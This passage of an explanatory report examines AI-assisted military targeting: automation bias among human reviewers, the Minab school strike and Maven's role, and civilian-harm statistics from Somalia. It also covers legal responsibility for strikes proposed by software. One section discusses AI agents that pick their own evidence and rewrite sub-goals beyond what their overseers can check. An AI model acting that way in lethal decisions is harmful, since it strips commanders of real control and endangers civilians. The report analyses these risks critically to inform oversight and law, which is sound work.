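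### Why reading the system's summary adds little

Suppose the software shows a reviewer a man's rating and three reasons for it: he shares a chat group with a fighter, has a new phone and has moved house. The reviewer agrees that these facts look suspicious. But the software marked him because of the same facts, and they would look just as suspicious if he drove an ambulance. The reviewer cannot tell from them whether he is a fighter or a civilian with the same profile.

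A reviewer can use a summary to catch obvious mistakes, such as a date of birth that would make the suspect six years old. Otherwise, the summary mostly shows that the software did what its developers built it to do. Human Rights Watch says users often cannot see how a machine-learning system produced an output or which data it used.

Fluent explanations may make it harder for a person to catch the machine's mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on an AI more when a language model explained its predictions, but their decisions became no more accurate. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. A paragraph that turns three weak clues into a story about a courier could likewise lead a tired analyst to accept a mistaken target.

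People also check a machine less effectively when it has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. B. says that staff checked Lavender at first and then stopped, which fits this pattern.

### Why rejecting good advice is also a failure

A reviewer who refused every proposal would avoid automation bias but would be useless. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

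Relying too little on the machine can also kill civilians. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. Software that warns of a clinic in the building, or of a phone that is no longer with its owner, protects people only if the officer believes it. If an officer wrongly dismisses a launcher that is about to fire, people in the town it hits may die.

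### When an AI agent chooses the evidence

The checks described so far assume that a person can at least access the evidence. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that AI agents undermine this assumption. An agent here is a program that uses a language model to decide its own steps and operate other tools. In her example, a commander says that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and asks the agent to identify the truck. The agent compares the sensor feeds, detects a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes on three cameras, and reports the most likely truck.

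Such an agent may decide which sensors to rely on, whether to send another drone and when its confidence is high enough to involve a person. It breaks the commander's goal into smaller goals and revises them as events change. It also draws on earlier cases, so it may respond differently to two situations that look the same to the operator.

Davidovic argues that, at a minimum, human judgement must be a key part of the explanation of why this target was hit and not another. Usually the main reason is how someone selected and interpreted the data. If an AI agent does that work, she concludes, a person's final approval is little more than "window-dressing".

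One reply is that human judgement has only moved to an earlier stage, when developers design and test the agent and commanders set its goals. Davidovic accepts that people need not decide at every step, and that judgement before deployment can count. But she thinks an agent that rewrites its own sub-goals displaces human judgement, because it puts too much distance between the strike and what the developers and commanders intended.

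She also does not think supervisors could watch the agent in real time, because it processes too much information. They would need a second AI to watch it, and would then be judging whether that AI worked rather than whether the man was a fighter.

She uses a comparison to answer those who say that the military officer still makes the final decision. A police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near a murder and owns the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor then charges an innocent man. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the police officer's omission explains the error.

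The comparison is persuasive if the prosecutor sees only the file, but less so if she can question the police officer and search for the video herself. A reviewer who could open the reports that an agent discarded, and send a drone to look again, would still contribute something. This would be feasible for a few targets an hour but not for 1,000. Human analysts have always filtered what commanders see too, but their filtering is human judgement, and a commander can ask them to defend it.

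Davidovic limits her claim to agents that combine data or manage a battle, and thinks human involvement can still make simpler tools such as object recognition safer. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have deployed such agents, but points to the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which calls for agents in work from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". She considers a ban unrealistic and instead wants tests of people and agents working together, and fixed controls that the language model cannot reinterpret. One control might send every proposed strike inside a mapped residential area to an officer, regardless of the agent's confidence.

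### Remedies at the reviewer's desk

Requiring a second source does the most to reduce errors like Lavender's. Suppose software marks 1,000 people, 100 of them civilians. A second source, such as intercepted orders, confirms 80% of the fighters and 10% of the civilians. The confirmed list then has 730 names, ten of them civilians, so the error rate falls from 10% to 1.4%. However, 180 fighters remain unconfirmed and need more work. The second source must also be independent. If it draws on the same phone records as the software and confirms 80 of the civilians along with the 720 fighters, the list has 800 names and is still 10% wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite research that also supports independent verification as a way to reduce automation bias.

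A forced delay is easier to impose, since the software can block approval for the first five minutes. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, had 17 people search for targets from a virtual drone while an AI coloured each object red or blue. When the AI was wrong, people were right 50.2% of the time if its cue came at once and 61.1% if it came later. The slower AI was also more accurate, so the delay may not have caused the difference. The later cue also gave people time to form their own opinion first. A pause after the reviewer has seen the score may achieve much less, especially if there is nothing else to examine.

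Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's advice can take longer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* cites a study in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the advice before deciding. A military could check a score like Lavender's by hiding the ratings and giving analysts the raw files of marked and unmarked people mixed together. If the analysts could not tell the two groups apart, they would have reason to doubt the list.

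Supervisors could test whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting files of people whom investigators have already cleared, such as the man who delivers cooking gas to fighters, and counting the approvals. Kahn and colleagues did something similar when they deliberately gave cadets wrong advice. If reviewers approved 20 of 50 planted files, their estimated miss rate for such errors would be 40%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. The test requires records of cleared people, which Israel had not kept by 2021, according to JINSA. It also requires a reliable safeguard that removes every planted name before anyone assigns a weapon.

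Audits of rejection rates take less work because they use decisions that reviewers have already made. They are good at exposing reviewers who approve everything. If one name in ten is wrong, the chance that 100 names in a row are all correct is less than one in 30,000, so a reviewer who has approved 100 in a row has almost certainly approved a civilian. A higher rejection rate reveals much less about how well a reviewer checks. Suppose 100 names on a list of 1,000 are wrong, and two reviewers each reject 100 names. One catches 80 of the mistakes and leaves a list that is about 2% wrong, while the other rejects names at random and leaves it 10% wrong. Auditors can only tell the two apart with planted cases or later investigation. A target for rejections would encourage reviewers to reject names at random.

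All these remedies take time, so they work only if someone limits the queue. In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) simulate a system that cuts the flow of tasks when a person's mental workload passes a set level. They assumed the inputs and did not test the idea on people, but a commander could apply it with simple arithmetic. If a proper check takes an hour, 20 people can complete 240 in a 12-hour shift. A commander who wants 1,000 targets in that shift needs 84 reviewers, or has to accept that 760 targets will not be properly checked.

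## What do past strikes show about error and civilian harm?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. It is the best-documented mistake in a campaign that relied on targeting software. The physical evidence is strong, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The public account of how the school became a target therefore depends on anonymous officials, who may be protecting themselves or their departments.

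### The attack and the dead

The school building once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard base. According to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, the authorities fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago. Satellite images show a wall between the school and the base by October 2016, a sports pitch by August 2017, and yards with pink and blue walls by 2018. Some pupils were children of Guard officers from the base, and others came from local families.

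When bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, the school's staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. The provincial governor said the strike came at about 10:45 (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but the research group Forensic Architecture puts it at about 11:22. In its reconstruction, nine strikes hit the area within a minute and a half, and the school was the fourth building struck.

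The weapon was a Tomahawk, which only the United States was firing in that war, as Shalev (2026) points out in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. President Trump at first blamed Iran and months later still said, "I don't think it was us." But Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, conceded in May that the military's own inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. A UN fact-finding mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces were responsible, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

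Counts of the dead vary.

| Source | Killed | Details |
|---|---|---|
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, 11 March | At least 175 | An early report |
| Iranian state media | 168 | The figure Iran's negotiators and football team later adopted |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 157 victims identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger |
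| UN mission | 157 | Report of September 2026 |

The early death tolls were inevitably rough because the explosion left many bodies unrecognisable, Iran cut off the internet, and most foreign journalists could not enter the country. Airwars' range is the most useful because its lower end is based on victims identified by name. The later counts differ by a dozen at most, and in each, about three in four of the dead were children.

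### An old record and a lost correction

The first explanation to leak was that the strike relied on outdated targeting data. The New York Times reported this on 11 March, along with the military investigators' provisional finding that the United States was responsible. The coordinates reportedly came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose records still listed the building as part of the Guard's base. Human Rights Watch (2026) responded that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

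One analyst had recognised the building as a school about seven years earlier. A US official told Associated Press that this discovery was not shared widely enough between intelligence and military staffs, and that the people who developed targets did not know about it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, identifies two central failures. The analyst's note was missed, and computer systems did not exchange data. In July CNN reported that users had ignored warnings from military intelligence systems that the information about this target was out of date.

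The UN mission gave a different reason for the strike. It reported that US forces had intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and that they failed to verify it adequately. It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes, and concluded that the missile hit the building US forces had aimed at.

Both explanations could be true. A report about a commander could explain why planners wanted to hit the site that morning, and the old record could explain why they did not realise that one of its buildings was a school. Correcting the record would have shown them the school, but it would not have exposed a mistake about the commander. Planners also need evidence that a commander is in the building they intend to hit. The mission wrote to the US government three times and, according to Shalev, got no reply, so it had no help from Washington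 in settling these questions.

The US inquiry has moved slowly. The Pentagon raised it to a higher level in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. CNN later reported that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In July members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), which were still unpublished on 23 October (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

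### What was Maven's part?

In early reports on the Iran school strike, former military officials and others familiar with the operation told the news site Semafor that people, not AI, had caused the disaster, as Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) recounts. Six months later, Bloomberg reported that the Maven software had recommended the school site as a target. Its sources described a "cascade of preventable failures" that included gaps in information about the site, cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI.

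These reports conflict less than their headlines suggest, because "recommended" could mean several things. Maven may have given a high rank to an entry from an old target list. It may have classified the building as military from satellite images. A language model may have summarised the file and left out the analyst's note. If Maven only ranked an old entry, it passed on a human error, perhaps with more apparent authority than before. The reports about old coordinates make this the most likely explanation, but only the unpublished inquiry could confirm it.

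David Petraeus, a retired general and former US commander in the region, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is probably right, but it does not establish what this person saw or whether anyone mentioned the warnings.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan: the 2015 attack on a medical facility, which killed at least 42 people, and the 2021 strike in Kabul. The comparison shows that a military can make such mistakes without AI, but not whether AI makes them more or less common. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but argues that AI targeting systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgements.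 A wrong database entry does no harm while nobody uses it, so software that can search the whole database and prepare every entry for attack makes each old mistake more dangerous.

### Old data, false correlations and haste

The Kabul strike was a different kind of error from the one in Minab, where the school had once been part of a military base and the record was correct until the building became a school. In Kabul, a drone crew followed an aid worker's white Toyota for about eight hours after it stopped at a building they associated with Islamic State. They mistook the water containers he loaded for explosives. His behaviour fitted their idea of a bomber, although he had never been one.

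A recent photograph would have exposed the error in Minab, because the pitch and the painted walls were visible from above. More recent footage of the man in Kabul would have shown the same car and containers. To avoid that mistake, the crew needed a different kind of evidence, such as his employer's name. Minab is therefore strong evidence about the lists that any targeting system relies on, but weak evidence about programs like Lavender, which can be wrong about a person even when every record is current.

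Software can help identify old data because every record can carry a date. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that targeting platforms can flag how recent their data are and prompt further checks. The institute argues that if Maven used outdated data, somebody failed to configure it properly and the error was preventable. CNN's account suggests that warnings may have appeared and users may have dismissed them. If so, the software needed a rule that blocked approval until someone had looked at a new image.

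Haste may explain why nobody caught the mistake in the last days before the war, but it cannot explain why a correction went missing for seven years. According to Bloomberg's sources, Trump's request in the final days of February for an overwhelming assault left less time to compile targets. Planners had prepared many of the opening targets long before, but the final review of those targets could still have been hurried.

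Such a review would not have taken very long. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a target's record with a recent satellite image. For 1,000 targets, that is about 167 hours of work, or a little over eight hours each for a team of 20. Checking who uses each building would take far longer, but this quick comparison might have been enough to notice a school. If the planners normally made this check and skipped it to meet the deadline, speed was a cause of the deaths. If they never made it, a slower campaign might have hit the school too. The published accounts do not show which happened.

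By 1:47 p.m., after the first missiles, Iranian media were reporting a strike on a school. Forensic Architecture places another wave of strikes on the area at about 2:30 and argues that US forces had an opportunity to reassess their mistake before attacking again. US forces assess civilian harm only in a later phase, so a crew could report a successful hit without learning what it had hit.

The UN mission examined another strike from the same day, on a sports complex in the town of Lamerd. Rona (2026) says in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission faulted the choice of a missile that scatters fragments over a wide area. Central Command denies striking Lamerd that day. If the mission is right, even perfect data about the target would not have protected the people nearby, because the weapon was unsuitable for the location. The two strikes together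 killed at least 178 civilians, according to the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

### Cuts to the staff who protect civilians

At the direction of Congress, the Pentagon created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in late 2022. Its work included updating the no-strike lists, which name protected sites such as schools and hospitals. After Pete Hegseth became defense secretary in 2025, he cut the office heavily and this work stopped, according to Wes Bryant, who led its assessments of civilian harm. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the Minab bombing was a natural result of these cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. An inspector general's report found that the military lacked the people, tools and infrastructure to meet its legal duties on civilian casualties.

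The timing supports only part of this argument. The analyst recognised the school in about 2019, years before the office existed, and the correction had failed to reach the target developers before Hegseth arrived. Bryant himself says the no-strike list was known to be out of date while he worked there. The cuts therefore did not cause the original error, but they removed people whose job was to find such errors. Nobody can say whether a fully staffed office would have reached Minab's entry before February 2026.

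No-strike lists protect only the places that someone has entered, and more staff would not entirely remove this weakness. A new school is missing from the list until an analyst adds it. If target developers treat a missing entry as clearance, the newest schools are in the most danger.

### More AI as the remedy

The US military's response to Minab includes more AI. The Decoder reports that AI is supposed to close the gaps the inquiry exposed, which means using it to verify intelligence as well as to propose targets. A program could compare every entry on a target list with recent images, look for notes in other agencies' files and send conflicting records to an analyst. Software is in principle well suited to this work, because people put off the dull job of reading thousands of old files, and a search can find a note that they missed.

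This remedy would recover the lost correction only if the program can open the files that contain it. The program also needs a source that does not depend on the old record, such as a recent image or the school's own website. If a language model reads five reports about the Guard base in Minab that all copied the same entry from 2012, it may count that outdated entry as confirmed five times.

A verification tool can also create false confidence. An officer who sees a green mark beside a target may take it as proof that someone has checked how the building is used, when the program has only found no conflict in the data. To find out how reliable the tool is, Central Command would have to test it on sites whose use has changed and count how many it misses. It would also have to decide who may override an alert. The software may change very little if the people who dismissed the warnings before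 Minab can dismiss the new ones just as easily.

### Barisha: a correct detection and two deaths

Maven's detection of a vehicle during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi shows how software can contribute to a disputed death without mislabelling anything. Most US surveillance was trained on the compound, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a 35-year-old man named Barakat home. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they had spent the day working at an olive press.

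After Maven detected the car, the ground commander called in an attack that killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review that it opened after NPR investigated, according to Shabibi.

If Barakat is telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and two civilians died who would probably have driven past unseen without it. If the military is right, the software alerted troops to a threat their own observers had missed. Either way, the detection would count as a success in a test of object recognition, because a vehicle was there.

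For this reason, accuracy in recognising objects is a poor measure of civilian harm. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at roughly 60%, against 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Those figures are old and newer models are probably better, but even perfect object recognition would not have shown the commander who was in the car. Better detection gives forces more objects to decide about, and each decision still needs evidence about the people involved.

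### Did Maven make strikes in Somalia more deadly?

A single strike cannot show whether targeting software raises or lowers civilian harm overall, so *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the US campaign in Somalia before and after Maven arrived at the Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Developers had first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. The man in charge of integrating the system described the country as "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars of the time.

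Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived, and he finds no evidence that the software reduced it or made targeting more accurate. These findings count against the claim that AI has already made US strikes safer, but they do not show that Maven caused the increase, because the war was changing at the same time.

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. This exempted commanders there from an earlier rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not kill civilians. Strikes then rose sharply, with Amnesty International counting 34 in the last nine months of 2017, more than in 2012 through 2016 combined, and 47 in 2018. Maven was in Somalia for at most the last month of 2017, so it cannot explain why strikes began to increase. The looser rules are a confounder, because they could have increased civilian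 deaths with or without new software.

More strikes usually mean more civilian deaths, so a comparison should include deaths per strike as well as total deaths. The table uses invented figures for two campaigns in which total deaths rose equally.

| | Strikes before | Deaths before | Strikes after | Deaths after | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign A | 20 | 10 | 100 | 40 | Fell from 0.5 to 0.4 |
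| Campaign B | 20 | 10 | 40 | 40 | Rose from 0.5 to 1 |

Each strike became slightly safer for civilians in campaign A, but there were five times as many, while each strike in campaign B became twice as dangerous. Even the increase in campaign B would not prove that software was to blame, since the looser rules could have led commanders to accept more risk to bystanders in each attack. If Maven found the additional targets in campaign A, it could have contributed to the higher total civilian harm there, even though each strike was safer.

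A better comparison would use a country where the same rules changed but Maven arrived later. Yemen might qualify, because Trump also loosened the rules for parts of it in 2017. If Maven was not yet in use there, researchers could compare how deaths per strike changed in the two countries and attribute some of the difference to the software. They would still have to account for other differences between the wars, such as how closely outside groups recorded civilian deaths.

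The biggest obstacle to measuring Maven's effect is that the military keeps secret which strikes it supported. Shabibi can compare strikes before and after Maven's arrival, but can't compare the strikes it supported with the rest. If Maven contributed to one strike in ten, even a large effect on those strikes would barely show in the average for all strikes.

### The case that AI can protect civilians

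Many civilians die because an attacker does not know they are there, and software could help detect them. CNA, a US research organisation that analyses military operations, has proposed using AI to warn forces when civilians enter a target area, or when something has changed since planners estimated the likely harm. Another program would alert a crew if it lost the vehicle it was following and began tracking a different one. Others would look for protected symbols, such as a red cross on a roof.

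A tool that warns of civilians can be useful even if its accuracy would be unacceptable in a program that proposes people for attack. Suppose planners prepare 1,000 strikes, and civilians are present without their knowledge at 50 of the sites. A tool that detects 40 of these cases and gives a false alarm at 10% of the other 950 sites produces 135 alerts, of which about 30% are correct. But a false alarm leads to a second look and perhaps a missed opportunity, while a correct alert may prevent deaths. If a program that marked people as fighters were right only 30% of the time, most of the people it marked would be civilians.

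The ten sites that the tool misses are the main danger. Planners who used to study every site might now study only the 135 with an alert, and overlook civilians they would once have noticed. The tool therefore helps most when it is added to the existing checks, and can do harm if a commander uses it to justify dropping them.

The three strikes described above would have tested different parts of CNA's proposal. An alert about changes at a site fits the Minab case, where a decade of images showed a school taking shape, although the reported warnings about old data had no effect. In Kabul, a program that recognised children near the car might have stopped the strike, since seven of the ten dead were children. In Barisha, the problem was the identity of adults inside a vehicle, which no camera could have shown.

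Armed forces have mostly used the software to generate more targets, although some argue that precise identification could let them achieve the same result with fewer strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted by O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says the systems now serve primarily to maximise efficiency by generating as many potential high-value targets as possible. A commander could then truthfully say, as in campaign A, that strikes had become safer on average, even though more civilians had died than before.

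Supporters can reply that the extra strikes might save lives by shortening a war. The war with Iran offers little evidence for this. O'Connor reports that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region nearly nine months after the first strikes.

### Which data would settle the matter?

Armed forces already hold most of the information that researchers would need. For each strike, and for each proposal that staff rejected, the useful facts are:

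- which software contributed, and whether it found the target, ranked it or only summarised the file;
- the date of the newest evidence about the target;
- which checks people made, how long they took, and which warnings they overrode;
- how many civilians the strike harmed, according to the military and to independent investigators.

The independent count is essential because any tool will look safe if the military rejects most claims of harm. The US military does not count Barakat's two friends as civilian deaths, so a study relying on official figures would record the Barisha strike as a success for Maven.

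With these records, researchers could compare similar strikes that did and did not involve software. They would have to match the strikes by type of target, rules in force, weapon and number of people nearby. Otherwise, AI might look safe because commanders used it mostly against isolated launchers, or dangerous because they used it mostly in cities.

Studies of whether a targeting tool reduces civilian harm would also need many cases. Suppose that 20% of strikes harm civilians and a new tool cuts this to 10%. A study would need about 200 strikes with the tool and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement with the usual statistical test. If harm falls from 2% to 1%, it would need about 2,300 in each group. The 47 strikes in Somalia in 2018 were too few to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. The 13,000 targets that US forces hit in Iran could be enough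 for a reliable answer, if some of those strikes did not depend on the software.

A military can test its warning tools on past strikes without waiting for another war. It could take the files on the first 1,000 targets in Iran, remove everything added after 27 February, and run a verification program on them. Independent investigators who know which sites turned out to be schools, clinics or homes could then count how many of those the program flagged and how many false alarms it gave. Developers should not tune the program on the Minab school beforehand, because it might then recognise that school but still miss others.

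## Who is responsible when an automated proposal leads to an unlawful strike?

Software built by a private company marks the ambulance driver from the invented town as a member of the armed group because of his chat group, new phone and new address. A captain listens for a male voice and confirms the name after 20 seconds, and an aircraft bombs the driver's home that night. The captain's colonel has approved the whole list, although a test showed that about one name in ten was wrong.

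The driver's death could lead to a claim against the state, a trial of the captain or the colonel, and a lawsuit against the company. Each requires proof of different facts, so the state may owe compensation for the death even if nobody committed a crime.

### Why the state answers for its forces

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers disobey orders. The Hague Convention of 1907 required states to pay compensation for violations by their forces, and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I repeats the rule. The state is equally responsible for a strike whether an officer got the target's name from an automated proposal or from an informer's letter.

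The state must also have broken a rule, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake counts as a breach. The Protocol forbids making civilians "the object of attack". On a strict reading, the military broke this rule by aiming a bomb at a civilian, whatever the captain believed. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, writes that the strike on the Iranian school appears to have breached the bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects.

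On a more lenient reading, forces make a civilian the object of attack only if they know the person is a civilian or have no reasonable grounds for thinking otherwise. Supporters of this reading point out that the law generally judges commanders on the information they had at the time, and that no army can guarantee it will never make a mistake.

The two readings often lead to the same result because states have a separate duty to verify targets. If checking the ambulance service's staff list was feasible and would have cleared the driver, the state broke that duty even if the captain was sincere. In 2004, for example, a claims commission set up by Eritrea and Ethiopia held Eritrea liable for cluster bombs that hit a school and its neighbourhood in 1998. The commission did not find that Eritrea had deliberately targeted civilians, but ruled that it had failed to take all feasible precautions.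 The readings lead to different results only when forces did everything feasible and still killed a civilian. In that case, only the strict reading entitles the family to compensation.

According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), the state responsible owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. Families rarely have a court where they can claim it. States are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts, and the US law on compensating foreigners for harm caused by US forces excludes harm from combat. The driver's family would probably depend on whatever the state chose to offer.

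### What must the captain have intended?

Rona (2026) explains in *The Iranian School Strike* that not every violation of the law of armed conflict is a war crime. A state that withholds the monthly pay it owes prisoners of war breaks the Third Geneva Convention, but no prosecutor would call that a war crime. To convict the captain, a court would have to establish his state of mind when he approved the strike.

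| State of mind | Meaning | How it could apply to the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | He wants to hit a civilian | He knows the driver is a medic and wants him dead |
| Knowledge | He is practically certain that he will hit a civilian | He has read the staff list and approves anyway |
| Recklessness | He is aware of a substantial risk and takes it without good reason | He knows that one name in ten is wrong, has time to check and does not |
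| Negligence | He misses a risk that a careful officer would have noticed | Nobody told him the error rate and he never asked |

International courts agree that the crime of attacking civilians requires more than ordinary negligence and that purpose is enough. They have differed on whether recklessness is also enough, mainly because they apply different legal texts.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to "intentionally" direct attacks against civilians. The statute's general rule requires intent and knowledge, and a person intends a consequence if he is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have read this as requiring near certainty and have ruled that recklessness is not enough. Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, writes in a 2025 essay for the *Harvard National Security Journal*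 that crimes of this kind require direct intent, citing the court's 2008 Katanga decision. By that standard, a captain who thought the driver was probably a fighter is not guilty.

Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", which the ICRC's commentary interprets to include recklessness. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted that interpretation in 2003, when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić for the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo. Judges who followed the same interpretation could convict the captain if he knew about the error rate and had no good reason to skip further checks.

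The ICC's narrower standard matters for Gaza because Palestine has joined the court, although Israel disputes the court's jurisdiction. National courts apply their own law, under which recklessness may be enough for a conviction.

### Does accepting an error rate amount to intent?

The colonel knew the error rate when he approved the list. The table shows the chance that at least one strike is aimed at a misidentified civilian, for two error rates, assuming that each strike targets a different person and that the errors are independent.

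| Strikes | 10% of names wrong | 1% of names wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 100 | More than 99.99% | 63% |
| 1,000 | Practically 100% | More than 99.99% |

A prosecutor could argue that the colonel meets even the ICC's test because he was practically certain that acting on the list would kill people like the driver, even though he could not predict the driver's death in particular.

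The last row of the table shows that even a military that is wrong about only one target in a hundred is practically certain to attack a civilian by mistake if it fights for long enough. If this argument were right, and adding up strikes could turn a known risk into intent, every commander in a long air campaign would be a war criminal, however careful. The colonel also wanted every bomb to hit a fighter, which is hard to describe as directing attacks against civilians. Under the ICC's case law, a known error rate is therefore probably not enough for intent.

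Recklessness suits the case better because it depends on whether there was a good reason to take the risk. A 10% chance of error is easier to justify when striking a launcher about to fire than when striking a junior suspect asleep at home. In the earlier example, confirmation from a second, independent source cut the share of wrong names from 10% to 1.4%. If the colonel knew this check was available and skipped it to keep up the number of strikes, he was arguably reckless. If he had ordered every feasible check and 1.4% of the names were still wrong, he would have acted neither recklessly nor with intent, even though he knew the list still contained civilians.

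The percentage alone therefore does not determine guilt. A court would also need to know what the attack was meant to achieve, what disadvantages further checks would have had, and whether the colonel had reason to trust the figure. A colonel who lowered the threshold after the test could hardly defend himself by citing the test figure, which was measured at the higher threshold.

### What must a commander know and prevent?

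Command responsibility allows courts to convict commanders for crimes that their subordinates committed and they failed to prevent or punish. Under the Rome Statute, prosecutors must show that a military commander had effective control over a subordinate, knew or should have known that the subordinate was committing or about to commit a crime, and failed to take reasonable measures to stop it or have it investigated. The standard is harder for prosecutors to meet with a civilian superior, such as a defence minister, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The Yugoslavia tribunal also required more than "should have known" for military commanders, who had to have information that put them on notice.

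Such information could include reports of rescue workers among the dead, or an audit showing that a captain had approved hundreds of names in a row. The colonel could then require a second source, raise the threshold or take the captain off the job. If he did nothing, he could be responsible for later crimes that these measures would probably have prevented.

However, the colonel can be liable as a commander only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the captain honestly believed the list was right, he may have committed no crime that the ICC could try, and the colonel would then not be liable as a commander, even if his orders left the captain 20 seconds for each name. The software doesn't count as a subordinate either, because a commander cannot discipline a program or report it to a prosecutor. Bo cites an article on this point by the lawyer Alessandra Spadaro, "A Weapon is No Subordinate".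 Prosecutors would have to charge the colonel over his own decisions, such as ordering attacks on everyone above the threshold, and prove that he had the necessary intent.

National military law has a charge that is easier to prove. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) quotes an analysis of Minab in which Orenstein recommends Article 92 of the US military code, which covers failures to obey orders and neglect of duty. Prosecutors would have to show only that an officer had a legal duty and culpably neglected it, not that anyone meant to strike a school. This suits the captain's case, but the charge barely reflects the gravity of a killing, and the military has to bring it. After the 2015 attack on the medical facility in Afghanistan, the United States disciplined 16 people and charged none with a crime. It did not discipline anyone for the 2021 Kabul strike.

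### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the best-known version of the responsibility-gap argument in a 2007 article about autonomous weapons. The version below adapts his argument to software that proposes targets.

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a wrongful death only if that person had some control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Software that learns from data can mark people for reasons that its developers did not foresee and its users cannot inspect.
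3. For some wrongful deaths, therefore, no developer, officer or commander had enough control and foresight.
4. Software cannot be responsible either, because it does not understand what it does and punishment means nothing to it.
5. Therefore, nobody can fairly be held responsible for some wrongful deaths.

Sparrow's conclusion that using such weapons would be wrong also depends on the premise that somebody must be responsible for every death in a just war.

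The third premise is the most doubtful. The colonel did not foresee that the software would mark this driver, but he knew that about one in ten of the people it marked would be marked by mistake. People are often responsible for a risk even when they don't know whom it will harm. A manufacturer that sells brakes knowing that one set in ten fails cannot excuse a crash by not knowing whose brakes would fail. If nobody has measured the error rate, somebody still decided to use untested software to choose whom to kill. A gap in responsibility remains when people tested the software properly and took reasonable precautions, but the software still made an error that they had no reason to expect.

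There may also be nobody to hold responsible even when the software's behaviour is well understood. For example, a captain might trust the list because a colonel approved it, the colonel might trust the test, and the testers might assume that an officer will examine each name before a strike. Bo quotes the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe the same pattern in ordinary US airstrikes, where everyone involved can blame somebody else's part of the process. Each person may have made a mistake too small for a conviction.

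### Heller's reply and Bo's answer

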